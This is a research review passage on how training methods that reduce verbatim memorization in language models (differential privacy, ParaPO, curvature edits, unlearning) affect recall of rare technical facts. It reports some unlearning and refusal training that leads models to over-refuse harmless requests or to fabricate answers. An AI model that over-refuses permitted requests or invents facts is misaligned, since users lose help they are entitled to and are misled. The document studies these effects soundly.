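### Pretraining with differential privacy

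Google's VaultGemma, the privately pretrained model that Ramesh and colleagues tested, has one billion parameters. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that its privacy guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in ten billion. The guarantee protects sequences of 1,024 tokens, each of which may hold several short documents or part of a long one. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts separately, so the guarantee is weaker for repeated documents.

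Sinha and colleagues prompted VaultGemma with the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. All the earlier Gemma models they compared had detectable memorization. But on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions that the model must answer in its own words, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. GPT-2, a slightly larger model from 2019, scored 6.0%.

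Factual recall declined more than other abilities. VaultGemma kept about 80% of Gemma 3's margin over guessing on SIQA, a multiple-choice test about social situations, and 58% on ARC-Easy. On TriviaQA, where blind guessing scores almost nothing, it kept only 28% of Gemma 3's score, falling from 40% to 11%. Part of the gap may come from other differences, since VaultGemma used the data of the older Gemma 2 models. But many TriviaQA questions are about well-known people and places, so a drop this large suggests that the method makes a model lose far more than rare facts.

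The experiments by Ramesh and colleagues show how such a loss can lead to fabrication. The noise in private training flattened the model's predictions, so more probability went to tokens other than the most likely one, including wrong names and figures. Privately trained models also tended to repeat the same false claims across attempts. The GPT-J experiment included articles about recent AI products. On these subjects, 37.7% of the model's claims were correct with ordinary training, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. For the original model, which had seen none of the articles, the figure was 32.9%. The model trained at ε = 8, the stricter setting, still wrote about the new subjects even though the training had added no measurable knowledge of them.

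Ramesh and colleagues also found that privately trained models often had lower perplexity on the science articles than the ordinary model, although they got fewer facts right. Hans and colleagues found that a goldfish model predicts new text as well as an ordinary one if both train on the same number of visible tokens, which at k = 4 means giving the goldfish model a third more text. That result alone does not show that the two models are equally accurate on facts.

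### When facts and wording come apart

Both limits would do little harm if a model could learn facts without learning the sentences that state them. Two studies tested this by training models on invented facts, which could not have appeared in their earlier training data.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues resumed the pretraining of partly trained versions of the open OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They inserted passages about fictional subjects either once, ten times in the same words, or ten times in different words. After each training step, they measured the probability the model gave to a key phrase at the end of an original sentence, at the end of a paraphrase, and in a statement that combined several facts from the passage.

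These probabilities rose each time the model saw a passage, then declined until the next time. Exact repetition produced larger immediate gains on all three measures, including the paraphrases, but models usually forgot repeated text faster. By the end of the experiment, varied wording had taught the 7B model about as much as exact repetition. It had also reduced the advantage of the original wording, so that models predicted the key phrase almost as well in a paraphrase as in the original sentence. A safeguard that hides parts of one wording should therefore do less damage to knowledge learned from varied wording.

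Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) report stronger evidence for varied wording in *FictionalQA*. They used GPT-4o to invent events and describe each one in a structured list of facts and in documents of five styles, such as news reports and encyclopedia entries. They then continued training existing models on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. The lists produced the fastest verbatim memorization and the smallest improvement on multiple-choice questions about the events. The varied documents produced the largest improvement, which appeared well before the models could recite the documents.

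A technical standard reads more like the fact lists than the news reports, so a model may gain little usable knowledge from it even without a limit on copying. However, the set of lists was much smaller than the set of documents, so the models saw each list far more often, and the study can't separate the effect of style from that of repetition. Accuracy also rose, though slightly less, on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training. Some of the improvement must therefore come from familiarity with the style of the invented material, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues say they could not separate this familiarity from knowledge of the facts.

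Chang and colleagues' results also suggest that models lose many rare facts under ordinary training. If the gap between two encounters with a fact is too long, the gain from the first fades before the second, and the probability the model assigns to the fact never builds up. Chang and colleagues propose this as the reason models retain so little about rarely mentioned subjects. A fact that appears once in trillions of tokens would be an extreme case.

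The goldfish loss can lower a model's score only on facts that ordinary training would have taught it. Suppose an ordinarily trained model can answer 10% of questions about one-token figures that appear in a single wording. The goldfish loss would then lower that score by at most 2.5 percentage points at k = 4 and 0.2 points at k = 50. For four-token figures, the limits would be 6.8 and 0.8 points. Even with 14,000 such questions, about as many as MMLU contains, each model's score would have a sampling error of around 0.25 points, so a 0.2-point drop would be almost undetectable.

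Apertus allows a more sensitive test, because its training code and the scripts that rebuild its data are public. Researchers could calculate which figures the hash hid, then compare the model's accuracy on those with its accuracy on equally rare figures that remained visible. This comparison would not require a second model, but nobody appears to have published it.

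## Experiments that train a finished model to paraphrase

Developers can also train a model after pretraining to prefer a paraphrase to the text it has memorized. The closest test of this safeguard is *ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Paraphrase Preference Optimization. The method nearly ended one model's copying from books, but the model also lost nearly all its ability to quote public-domain works on request. Chen and colleagues did not test rare technical facts. Such training could distort them by suppressing wording that a fact depends on or by rewarding incorrect paraphrases.

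### How ParaPO works

The researchers took a million documents from a crawl of the web, gave the model the first 64 tokens of each and had it write the next 32. They kept the 16,000 segments, each 96 tokens long, on which its output came closest to the real text. They then had a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, rewrite every segment in different words, with the same meaning and about the same length. The prompt included no special instruction about figures, units or terms such as "shall".

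Each segment and its paraphrase form a pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of training a model to favour one text over another. For a memorized segment x and its paraphrase y, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − log(π(x)/π₀(x)) ] )

π(y) is the probability the model assigns to the paraphrase during training, and π₀(y) is the probability it assigned before this training began. π(x) and π₀(x) are the same probabilities for the segment. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1, scales the difference. The loss falls as the paraphrase becomes more probable relative to the segment.

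At the start of training, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the segment becomes 1,000 times less probable and the paraphrase's probability doesn't change, the loss falls to 0.41. It falls by the same amount if the segment becomes a million times less probable and the paraphrase 1,000 times less. Training can therefore reduce the loss while making both texts less likely and other texts more likely.

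In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues showed that those other texts can have the opposite meaning. When they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% on average, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained. In a larger experiment, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74% to 33%. Their theory predicts that the preferred text loses more probability when the model represents the two texts similarly. Removing the most similar pairs from the training data largely prevented the problem.

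*DPO-Shift* (2025) also reports that both the preferred and the rejected text lose probability. But *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a training step on one pair made the preferred text and similar texts more likely, and that the decline seemed to come from many pairs interfering with one another. ParaPO might be vulnerable to this interference because it trains on thousands of pairs that are alike by design. If the timber clause and a correct paraphrase of it both became less likely, an incorrect version with "should" or "12%" could become more likely.

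The evidence on ParaPO is more reassuring. Chen and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to 10,000 other web documents before and after training. Most hardly changed, and the main drops were in text the model had already predicted very easily, which is where memorized passages would be. This is evidence against broad damage, but the comparison did not test the paraphrases themselves.

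### Lost quotations and small losses in general knowledge

The copying scores below are the percentage of passages that a model continued with more than half of the original wording, measured by Rouge-L. The quotation scores apply the same threshold to direct requests for the opening of a public-domain book or for a poem. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. In the control versions, the pairs came from random web segments instead of memorized ones.

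| Model | Web copying | Book copying | MMLU | GSM8K | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4 | 15.6 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 26.5 |
| with ParaPO | 21.6 | 1.6 | 61.2 | 53.5 | 1.5 |
| with the random-segment control | 24.4 | 12.6 | 63.7 | 54.5 | 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.3 | 1.8 | 71.9 | 83.5 | 31.0 |
| with ParaPO | 29.5 | 0.6 | 70.8 | 86.5 | 12.5 |
| with the random-segment control | 33.1 | 1.8 | 70.7 | 84.0 | 26.0 |

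Anyone may copy the works in the quotation test, so ParaPO removed exact wording that no copyright safeguard needs to block. It also reduced copying from books, even though its training pairs included none of the test passages. Unlearning, tested for comparison, had little effect outside the books it targeted. The model trained with ParaPO seems to have learned to avoid memorized text in general. If so, training pairs built only from protected works might still damage recall of free ones, and the difference between drops would miss much of that harm.

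The random-segment control shows that this harm can occur even when the safeguard works poorly. On Llama, training on random segments removed only a fifth of the book copying but two-fifths of the successful quotations. Training on memorized segments made ParaPO much more effective against copying, but it also did much more damage to quotation.

An exact-wording fact is usually far shorter than the opening of a book, and ParaPO affected short runs of words much less than long ones. In stories that Llama wrote, the share of 11-word runs that also appear in a large collection of training text fell from 17.3% to 14.0%, while the share of five-word runs fell only from 99.0% to 98.4%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model learns to depart from memorized text after reproducing a long stretch of it. In the timber clause, that could happen right at the figure, since "11.5%" is the eleventh word.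 A model that answered the engineer in its own words would avoid this problem because it wouldn't be reciting the clause.

MMLU is again a weak test of rare facts, since its questions offer four answers and mostly cover widely taught subjects. Suppose 1% of the questions depended on facts as obscure as the moisture limit, and Llama originally answered them all correctly. If it could only guess on those questions after training, its score would fall by just 0.75 points. Most of the 2.8-point drop would then have to come from lost knowledge of more common facts or from general damage.

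Some of the drop in scores after ParaPO training may not reflect lost knowledge. ParaPO changes which wordings a model prefers, and that could shift its multiple-choice scores. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested a one-billion-parameter model on ARC-Easy with reworded answer options. The model correctly answered 102 questions it had previously missed but missed 149 it had previously answered correctly, so its score fell by 1.9 points with no change to the model.

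### What a permissive prompt brings back

Chen and colleagues also applied ParaPO to Tulu 3 8B, an open chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B. For some versions, they added "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No" to the system prompt of each training pair. The paraphrase was the preferred text in pairs marked "No", as usual, but the memorized segment was preferred in pairs marked "Yes". The last column below averages MMLU, GSM8K and a test of reasoning.

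| Version of Tulu 3 8B | Web copying | Quotations | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ParaPO | 19.9 | 28.0 | 73.9 |
| Plain ParaPO | 15.7 | 5.5 | 70.9 |
| Switchable, copying forbidden | 0.1 | 0.0 | 65.0 |
| Switchable, copying permitted | 14.4 | 21.0 | 71.5 |
| Switchable with general data, forbidden | 7.6 | 10.5 | 72.5 |
| Switchable with general data, permitted | 16.1 | 27.5 | 72.7 |

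In each switchable version, the two rows come from the same weights, so a quotation that returns under the permissive prompt was still stored in them. In the terms used for wrong answers, its absence under the other prompt was a recall failure, not an encoding failure. This doesn't show whether plain ParaPO only suppressed the quotations or also erased some of them, because its training was different. Plain ParaPO never rewarded reciting, while the version that recovered to 27.5 had trained on reversed pairs, and half of its training data was ordinary preference pairs meant to preserve its general abilities.

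The switch also allows a rare test of whether forbidding copying affects other answers. In the simpler switchable version, the forbidding prompt lowered the knowledge and reasoning average by 6.5 points. It also lowered the score on an instruction-following test from 77 to 53, so the model was probably answering badly in general. In the version with general data, the prompt reduced quotation by 17 points and the average by only 0.2 points. A model can evidently stop quoting on command and keep nearly all its common knowledge. However, nobody has run the same comparison on facts that appear in only one or two documents. Chen and colleagues also tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and larger models memorize more.

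### Copying and fact recall after ordinary instruction tuning

Most chatbots go through instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests helpfully and often includes DPO or a similar method. This reduces copying even when that isn't its purpose. Copying from books fell from 16.0% in the original Llama 3.1 8B to 1.2% in Tulu 3, an instruction-tuned version of it, while successful quotation rose slightly, from 26.5% to 28.0%. So a model can do less unprompted copying and still recite on request, which plain ParaPO did not achieve.

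*Memorization* (Ma, Domingo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar fall in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers gave the model 500-token passages from nine books on Project Gutenberg and compared the next 30 tokens it generated with the book's text. Before instruction tuning, it continued the typical passage from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* perfectly, and its output overlapped substantially with the text of four other books. Meta's instruction-tuned version scored close to noise on all nine. Only the tuned model received the passages in a chat format, which may explain part of the gap. Further training on other books brought back much of the popular text, so that text was still stored in the weights.

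The best evidence on whether models retain the facts comes from *COPYBENCH* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark with the same lead author as ParaPO. *COPYBENCH* measured literal copying from 16 copyrighted novels and tested models with 589 short questions about the novels' contents. It also had the models write stories and counted how many reused numerous events or characters from well-known novels. The fact scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the expected answer on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other scores are percentages.

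| Model | Literal copying | Event copying | Character copying | Fact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2.4 | 4.0 | 10.3 | 30.1 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 21.2 |
| Tulu 2 70B with DPO | 0.4 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5 | 6.9 | 15.6 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 30.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1.0 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 23.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 21.3 |

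Tulu 2 lost most of its literal copying but only 1.3 points of fact recall, so a model can copy much less without losing much fact recall. Meta's two chat models, which started from the same Llama 2 weights, lost nine or ten points along with nearly all their copying. That larger loss looks like the harm that the long-tail prediction describes, but Meta has not published its tuning data, so the extra loss could come from training against copying or from something unrelated.

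The smaller Llama 2 13B copied only 0.1% of passages before tuning, yet four tuned versions still lost between 3.0 and 4.7 points of recall, which suggests a cause unrelated to copying. The scoring may explain part of the loss, because F1 penalizes differences in wording. In one published example, "Dumbledore" scored only 0.67 out of 1 when the expected answer was "Albus Dumbledore". A chat model that adds a few words to a correct answer also loses points.

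Chen, Brahman and colleagues later ran ParaPO on parts of the same benchmark. On Tulu 3, literal copying fell from 0.1% to 0.0% and event copying from 2.0% to 1.2%, while character copying rose from 5.9% to 6.4%. The model could thus still reproduce names and plots from famous novels without copying their wording. This is weak evidence that a model would retain a technical fact such as a moisture limit, because thousands of web pages retell those names and plots in different words.

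### Whether paraphrases keep technical meaning

No published study appears to check whether a model trained to avoid memorized wording preserves the meaning of legal, medical or standards text. Chen and colleagues also report no check of the 16,000 paraphrases used in ParaPO training. One of the two sample pairs they print changes the meaning slightly. A user's complaint that a problem "will put people off this product" becomes a warning that it "may deter people". This hardly matters in a forum post, but in a standard the same kind of change would turn a definite statement into a hedge, and the training would reward it.

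Evidence from models without a copyright safeguard suggests that such shifts are common in some kinds of rewriting:

- Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, had Gemma 4 31B reword short passages and told it to retain every factual statement and qualification. In a review of 24 results, 20 showed a possible change of meaning beyond the one that Kaliutau had planted.
- Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries with their sources. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 stated their conclusions broadly, for example as advice or as a claim about all patients. So did 89 of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, a close relative of the model that wrote ParaPO's paraphrases, and 93 when the prompt asked for accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 24 with the accuracy prompt.
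- Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025), in *JUDGEBERT*, asked five law students to rate GPT-4-turbo's simplifications of 297 extracts from Quebec insurance forms. They point out that "automobile" and "vehicle" are near-synonyms in ordinary speech but not in Quebec law, where a bicycle is a vehicle. On a scale where 7 or more means legally accurate, three students gave 7.6 on average and the other two 4.3.

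Other studies found less distortion. Medical experts in *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* agreed in 80% to 85% of their ratings that the simplified texts were correct. Annotators in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) judged that reworded scientific claims seldom changed in meaning, though they disagreed about which ones had. Summaries and simplifications are meant to leave things out, so they probably contain more errors than a paraphrase as long as the original would.

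Even a high error rate in paraphrasing would affect few answers if the safeguard rarely forced a paraphrase. Suppose a model recites its source in 2% of its answers about standards, and one rewording in ten changes the rule. A safeguard that replaced every recitation with a rewording would then introduce errors into only 0.2% of the answers. Cooper and colleagues found near-zero coverage of technical books, which suggests that 2% may be too high for a little-read standard, although the rate could be well above 2% for the most quoted clauses.

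The training pairs may pose the larger risk. If a tenth of ParaPO's paraphrases altered the meaning, about 1,600 pairs would train the model to prefer an altered statement to the original. ParaPO's effect on copying spread from web pages to books, and a habit of softening or loosening claims might spread too. Pairs that favor accurate paraphrases might instead train the model to preserve meaning. In *Enhancing Paraphrase Type Generation* (2025), people ranked paraphrases partly by correctness, and a model trained with DPO came first more often than one with ordinary fine-tuning (the paper gives both 40% and 49% for DPO, against 33%).

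Screening thousands of technical pairs would require an automatic check, and the usual ones perform badly. *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) made 373 small edits to Quebec statutes that changed their legal effect, such as replacing "must" with "may" or multiplying an amount by ten. On a scale where an identical sentence is 0% and an unrelated one is 100%, seven common similarity measures scored these edits at only 2% to 4%. A method that tests whether each sentence logically implies the other scored them at 67%, perhaps partly because its training data contained similar edits.

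Language models can also miss such changes when judging paraphrases. Kaliutau changed one word in each of 80 passages, for instance from "roughly" to "exactly", and asked four models whether the meaning had survived. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when nothing else had changed, but 60 of 77 when the surrounding sentences were also reworded. When the prompt included a short checklist covering qualifications, negation, frequency and scope, it approved one of 78. A developer could apply the same checklist to ParaPO's pairs before training, although Kaliutau did not measure how many accurate paraphrases it would reject.

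## Experiments that delete memorized text from a model

Researchers have also tried to remove memorized text from trained models by editing selected weights or by training the models further to unlearn it. One of these experiments comes closer than any other to showing that an anti-copying measure damages rare facts most. It stopped an open model from reciting almost all of its memorized passages. The model's accuracy barely changed on common kinds of fact but fell by more than three-quarters on one of the rarest kinds.

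### How the curvature edit works

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, describe the edit in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. The edit relies on the curvature of the training loss. Changing a model's weights slightly in a given direction, meaning many weights at once in fixed proportions, may raise the loss steeply or hardly at all. The loss has high curvature in the directions where it rises steeply.

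A memorized passage has high curvature in a few directions, because a small change to the weights behind it can break the recitation. Each passage depends on different directions, but nearly every text uses the directions that support grammar or reasoning. Suppose, for illustration, that one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single passage in 10,000 and 0 for the rest, while a second has a curvature of 1 for every passage. The first averages 0.01 and the second averages 1, so the direction that matters most to the memorized passage looks almost flat across all the passages. Removing the flattest directions should therefore stop the recitation and preserve the shared abilities.

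Nobody can compute the exact curvature of a model with billions of weights, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran about 20 million tokens of training text through the open model OLMo-2 7B. For each weight matrix W, they recorded its inputs and its gradients, which measure how the loss responds to small changes in the matrix's outputs. They then found the main directions of the inputs (v₁, v₂ and so on, with strengths μ₁, μ₂ ...) and of the gradients (u₁, u₂ ..., with strengths λ₁, λ₂ ...). Any weight matrix is a sum of parts built from pairs of these directions:

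W = Σ Cᵢⱼ × uᵢvⱼᵀ, where the average curvature of each part is about λᵢ × μⱼ

The edit ranks the parts by curvature, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together account for 60% of the total, and sets the rest to zero. The researchers applied it to two matrices in each of three late layers. They used known memorized passages to choose these layers, but the edit itself needs no list of texts to remove, so it acts on both protected and free text.

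### What the model lost besides the text

Merullo and colleagues tested passages from the training data that the model could continue word for word for 48 tokens. Exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. They also tested historical quotations, for which the model had to supply only the last eight tokens, and there it fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities declined by very different amounts:

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
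|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from the weights alone | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

The second and third rows separate the loss of stored facts from the loss of the ability to answer questions. After the edit, the model's score on TriviaQA quiz questions fell from 78.0% to 64.8% when it answered from its weights alone, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when it could read the relevant Wikipedia page. The edited model could still read and answer, but it had lost access to some stored facts. Given the timber standard, it would probably still find the moisture limit.

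The most relevant result comes from a set of 26 factual relations, such as the capital of a country. Accuracy on the most common relations, including a country's largest city and a band's lead singer, rose or fell by a few points at most. Accuracy on the least common relations fell much further. For the chief executives of companies, it dropped by 78% relative to the original model, so a model that had named half of them correctly would now name 11%. Feldman's long-tail argument predicts this pattern.

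The ordering by frequency is only approximate. The researchers ranked the relations by how readily an earlier OLMo model, trained on different data, had formed a simple internal representation of each, which tends to correlate with frequency. They also ranked kinds of fact, not individual facts, so the result doesn't show what happens to an obscure example of a common relation. Frequency may not be the only cause. A model can often guess a country's largest city from general associations, but not an executive's name. But lead singers' names are just as hard to guess, and the edit hardly affected those.

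Even the rarest of these relations is better documented than the timber standard, since many web pages may name the head of a company. If the trend continues, the edit would remove an even larger share of the facts that appear in only one or two documents. But an ordinary model reproduces few of those facts even without the edit, so the loss in percentage points could still be small.

Subject tests show little about technical knowledge. On the engineering questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options, the score fell only from 15.4% to 14.6%, but the original model was already close to guessing, so its score had little room to fall. Chemistry fell from 16.3% to 12.0% and physics from 23.6% to 19.9%, while computer science stayed at about 26%. Some of these losses may come from arithmetic errors. In one school mathematics problem, the edited model repeated the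 original model's reasoning word for word but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Such a model could give an engineer a correct limit and then make a mistake when calculating with it.

The edited model could also fill gaps with invented details. Given the opening words of the first *Harry Potter* novel, it placed Privet Drive in London, although the books put it in Surrey. A one-billion-parameter version placed the family in "the village of Barnsley", in yet another county. These are story continuations, not answers to questions, but they show how a model that can no longer recite a text may still continue it fluently with false details.

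### A narrower edit with a smaller cost

The researchers compared their curvature edit with BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that, unlike theirs, needs a list of memorized passages. BalancedSubnet learns which weights to switch off so that the model fails on the listed passages but still predicts other text well. On similar passages outside the list, exact recitation fell to 6.0%, close to the curvature edit's result. On the historical quotations, which differed more from the list, the model still recited 60%.

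BalancedSubnet also did much less damage to stored facts than the curvature edit. TriviaQA scores fell by 1.4 points, compared with 13.2. On PopQA, another test of facts from the weights alone, they fell by 2.8 points, compared with 20.9. This suggests that suppressing copying broadly reduces factual recall more than suppressing listed passages does, although two methods on one model can't establish a rule. BalancedSubnet may not work as well on other models. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) reports that it left the older Pythia-6.9B model reciting 86.7% of its memorized passages, down from 89.3%. The edit also visibly damaged OLMo-2's output. The model often repeated the word "measure" where it would once have recited a passage, and sometimes did so in ordinary text.

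Perplexity, the usual measure of a model's general quality, did not reflect the difference in factual recall. On ordinary text it rose from 19.0 to 22.8 after the curvature edit and to 23.6 after BalancedSubnet, yet BalancedSubnet, with the slightly worse score, preserved far more facts. A rise of 20% or more would also be a serious drawback in a commercial product. Both methods are research edits, and Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed the memorized text. They expect that further training could bring some of it back.

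### Suppression, refusal and false replacements

In May 2026, Ye, Wang and colleagues compared three approaches to unlearning in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, using a set of tests they call RWKU+. Applied to the timber standard, the approaches would work as follows:

- Suppression lowers the probability of text about the target, without specifying what the model should write instead. The clause becomes less likely, and nothing in the training determines what replaces it.
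- Refusal training teaches the model to answer questions about the target with a phrase such as "I cannot provide information on that."
- Counterfactual training teaches the model a false replacement, so it would learn that the limit is, say, 14%.

Refusal training thus teaches the model a form of hedging, while counterfactual training teaches it to fabricate answers. These habits matter most if they spread to subjects that nobody wanted the model to forget.

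The researchers made two chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, forget 200 famous people. They divided the accuracy lost on unrelated questions by the accuracy lost on questions about those people and called the result the retain cost. One suppression method, gradient ascent, lowered Llama's accuracy by 45.5 points on questions about those people and 12.8 points on unrelated questions, a retain cost of 0.28. They also ran HaluEval, a general test of hallucination. The last two columns give the percentage of its results without a hallucination, so higher is better.

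| Method | Retain cost, Llama | Retain cost, Mistral | HaluEval, Llama | HaluEval, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | – | 70.8 | 81.9 |
| Suppression: gradient ascent | 0.28 | 0.45 | 65.7 | 77.2 |
| Suppression: NPO | 0.33 | 0.51 | 66.2 | 79.5 |
| Refusal: fine-tuning | 0.44 | 0.50 | 85.1 | 76.4 |
| Refusal: DPO | 0.54 | 0.58 | 91.8 | 71.5 |
| Counterfactual: fine-tuning | 1.30 | 1.60 | 38.2 | 70.6 |
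| Counterfactual: DPO | 0.92 | 0.91 | 44.9 | 33.5 |
| Counterfactual: AltPO | 0.61 | 0.71 | 45.4 | 56.6 |

All three counterfactual methods increased fabrication on unrelated questions by 11 to 48 percentage points, compared with 2 to 5 points for the suppression methods. With counterfactual fine-tuning, both models lost more accuracy on unrelated questions than on questions about the people they were supposed to forget.

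Refusal training damaged unrelated knowledge mainly on tests phrased as questions. Ye and colleagues attribute this to over-refusal, meaning that the model also refuses harmless requests. Over-refusal may also explain why Llama appeared to hallucinate less after refusal training, since a model that declines to answer makes fewer false statements. On Mistral, the same two methods increased hallucination by 5.5 and 10.4 points, the second nearly as much as counterfactual fine-tuning did, so training a model to refuse does not reliably prevent fabrication.

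Contradictions in the training text explain part of the problem with false replacements. One passage might say that Stephen King was born in Beijing and another that he was born in Tokyo. The researchers compared the weight changes that training on each passage in a pair would make. These changes partly opposed each other in nearly half of the pairs of false passages, but in less than 10% of the pairs of true ones. Deletion was more effective when the researchers wrote a consistent set of falsehoods for each person. Llama's accuracy on the targets then fell to 37.6%, compared with 48.8% after inconsistent training. Its accuracy on unrelated questions stayed at about 57%, well below the original 92.1%.

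Llama knew nearly all the answers, as the 92.1% shows, so they must have been well documented, unlike rare technical facts. The methods also had a different target from a copyright safeguard, because they tried to erase facts about people, and copyright does not protect facts. A developer who used these methods to stop a model from reciting the timber standard might deliberately delete the moisture limit, with no legal need to do so.

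### Which of the targeted facts survive

A fact's connections to other knowledge also influence how deletion affects it. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (posted in 2025, revised in 2026), Shah, Hu and Le made four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters forget the *Harry Potter* books or the US senators of 2000–2010. They sorted the content of the models' answers into factual recall, non-factual content and hallucination. An ordinary accuracy score would count the last two as failures without separating them, although they can have different causes.

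For each subject, the researchers drew a network that links people, places and events mentioned together in the source texts. They then scored how entangled each prompt was, meaning how close the names in it lay to the centre of the network:

entanglement = Σ (mentions of the name in the prompt × 0.85^steps)

"Steps" is the number of links from the name to the nearest central figure. A prompt that mentions one central figure and one person two links away scores 1 + 0.72 = 1.72.

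Before unlearning, highly entangled prompts produced more recall, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). The researchers then tried two unlearning methods. The first, which Eldan and Russinovich introduced in 2023, trains the model to continue prompts about the subject with generic text. Entangled prompts still produced more recall afterward, but the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. The second method combines gradient ascent on the subject with a penalty for changing the model's other output. It reversed the relation, with correlations of −0.14 to −0.25. The most entangled prompts then produced the least recall and the most hallucination.

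Shah and colleagues attribute the reversal to shared weights. A well-connected fact depends on weights that many other targeted facts also use, so each step of gradient ascent on those facts damages it again. If so, a little-connected technical clause might survive gradient ascent better than a famous one, but the generic-text method worse. Both predictions concern facts in the deleted material, and the researchers did not measure individual facts outside it.

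The researchers argue that entanglement causes these effects, because rewriting a prompt to raise its entanglement score changed recall in the expected direction. Rewriting raised recall from 11% to 69% after the generic-text method and lowered it from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. But the rewriting often changed more than the entanglement. For example, one sentence about Hermione protecting her friends became one that named the spell, the place, the battle and two companions. The longer prompt gave the model much more information, and it may also have looked more like the text that gradient ascent had suppressed.

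The scoring is another weakness. Under the published instructions, the judging models estimate what percentage of a response is verifiable, unverifiable or false without seeing the question or the correct answer. A true statement that did not answer the question could therefore count as factual recall. The experiment is better evidence that different unlearning methods lead to different failures than of how often each failure occurs.

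### Why deleting one fact can harm its neighbours

Sondej and Yang (2025) give an example of unlearning that damages more than its target in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. Training a model to be less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" can weaken the link between France and Paris, but it can also weaken the model's ability to process the word "capital" or its tendency to follow "is" with an answer. By comparing weight changes, they estimated that unlearning this fact would also unlearn, 84% as strongly, the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

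Technical standards could be especially vulnerable to this effect because their clauses are so similar. Many contain some version of "shall not exceed" followed by a figure and a condition. Making a model unlearn the moisture limit in one standard might therefore weaken its recall of the limits in others, including some that are free to quote.

Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, identifies patterns in the model's internal activity and gradients that are common across the training texts. It removes those patterns before calculating the weight changes, so the changes mostly affect what is specific to the target. They tested it on hazardous biological and computer-security knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B, and stopped training once the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. The competing methods achieved almost nothing within that limit.

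They also found that much apparent forgetting is reversible. In 50 unlearning runs, they later trained the model on other facts from the same field, which restored some of the targeted knowledge, but only what the model had lost after its general loss had risen by more than 0.1%. Unlearning that broadly damages the model thus seems to cause recall failures for many facts, which stay in the weights but become harder to retrieve.

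### The 2026 editing methods

Two methods from 2026 aim to interfere less with the rest of the model. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes a few neurons for each memorized passage. A neuron has an activation, which depends on the text so far, and an output vector, which makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. The method alters the output vector so that it gives less support to a particular token in the passage, whereas earlier methods switched off the whole neuron.

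The researchers tested 634 passages that the first OLMo-7B model could reproduce closely or exactly for 20 tokens. With at most five changes per passage, they could still recover 24.5% of the passages by generating 21 outputs for each. REVS, an earlier editing method, left 32.0% recoverable. After each single edit, average scores on common-sense, science and factual questions changed by less than 0.4 points.

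Hakimi and colleagues found much more damage with a more specific test. They collected other texts in which the correct next word was the token the edit had suppressed and the original model had predicted it. The edit disrupted 19.3% of these predictions, compared with 4.1% for REVS. With up to 20 changes per passage, only 2.1% of the passages remained recoverable, but the edit disrupted 53.3% of the predictions. The method skips common function words and punctuation, so in the timber clause it could well suppress "moisture" or part of the figure. The model might then be less likely to answer 11 where another standard requires it.

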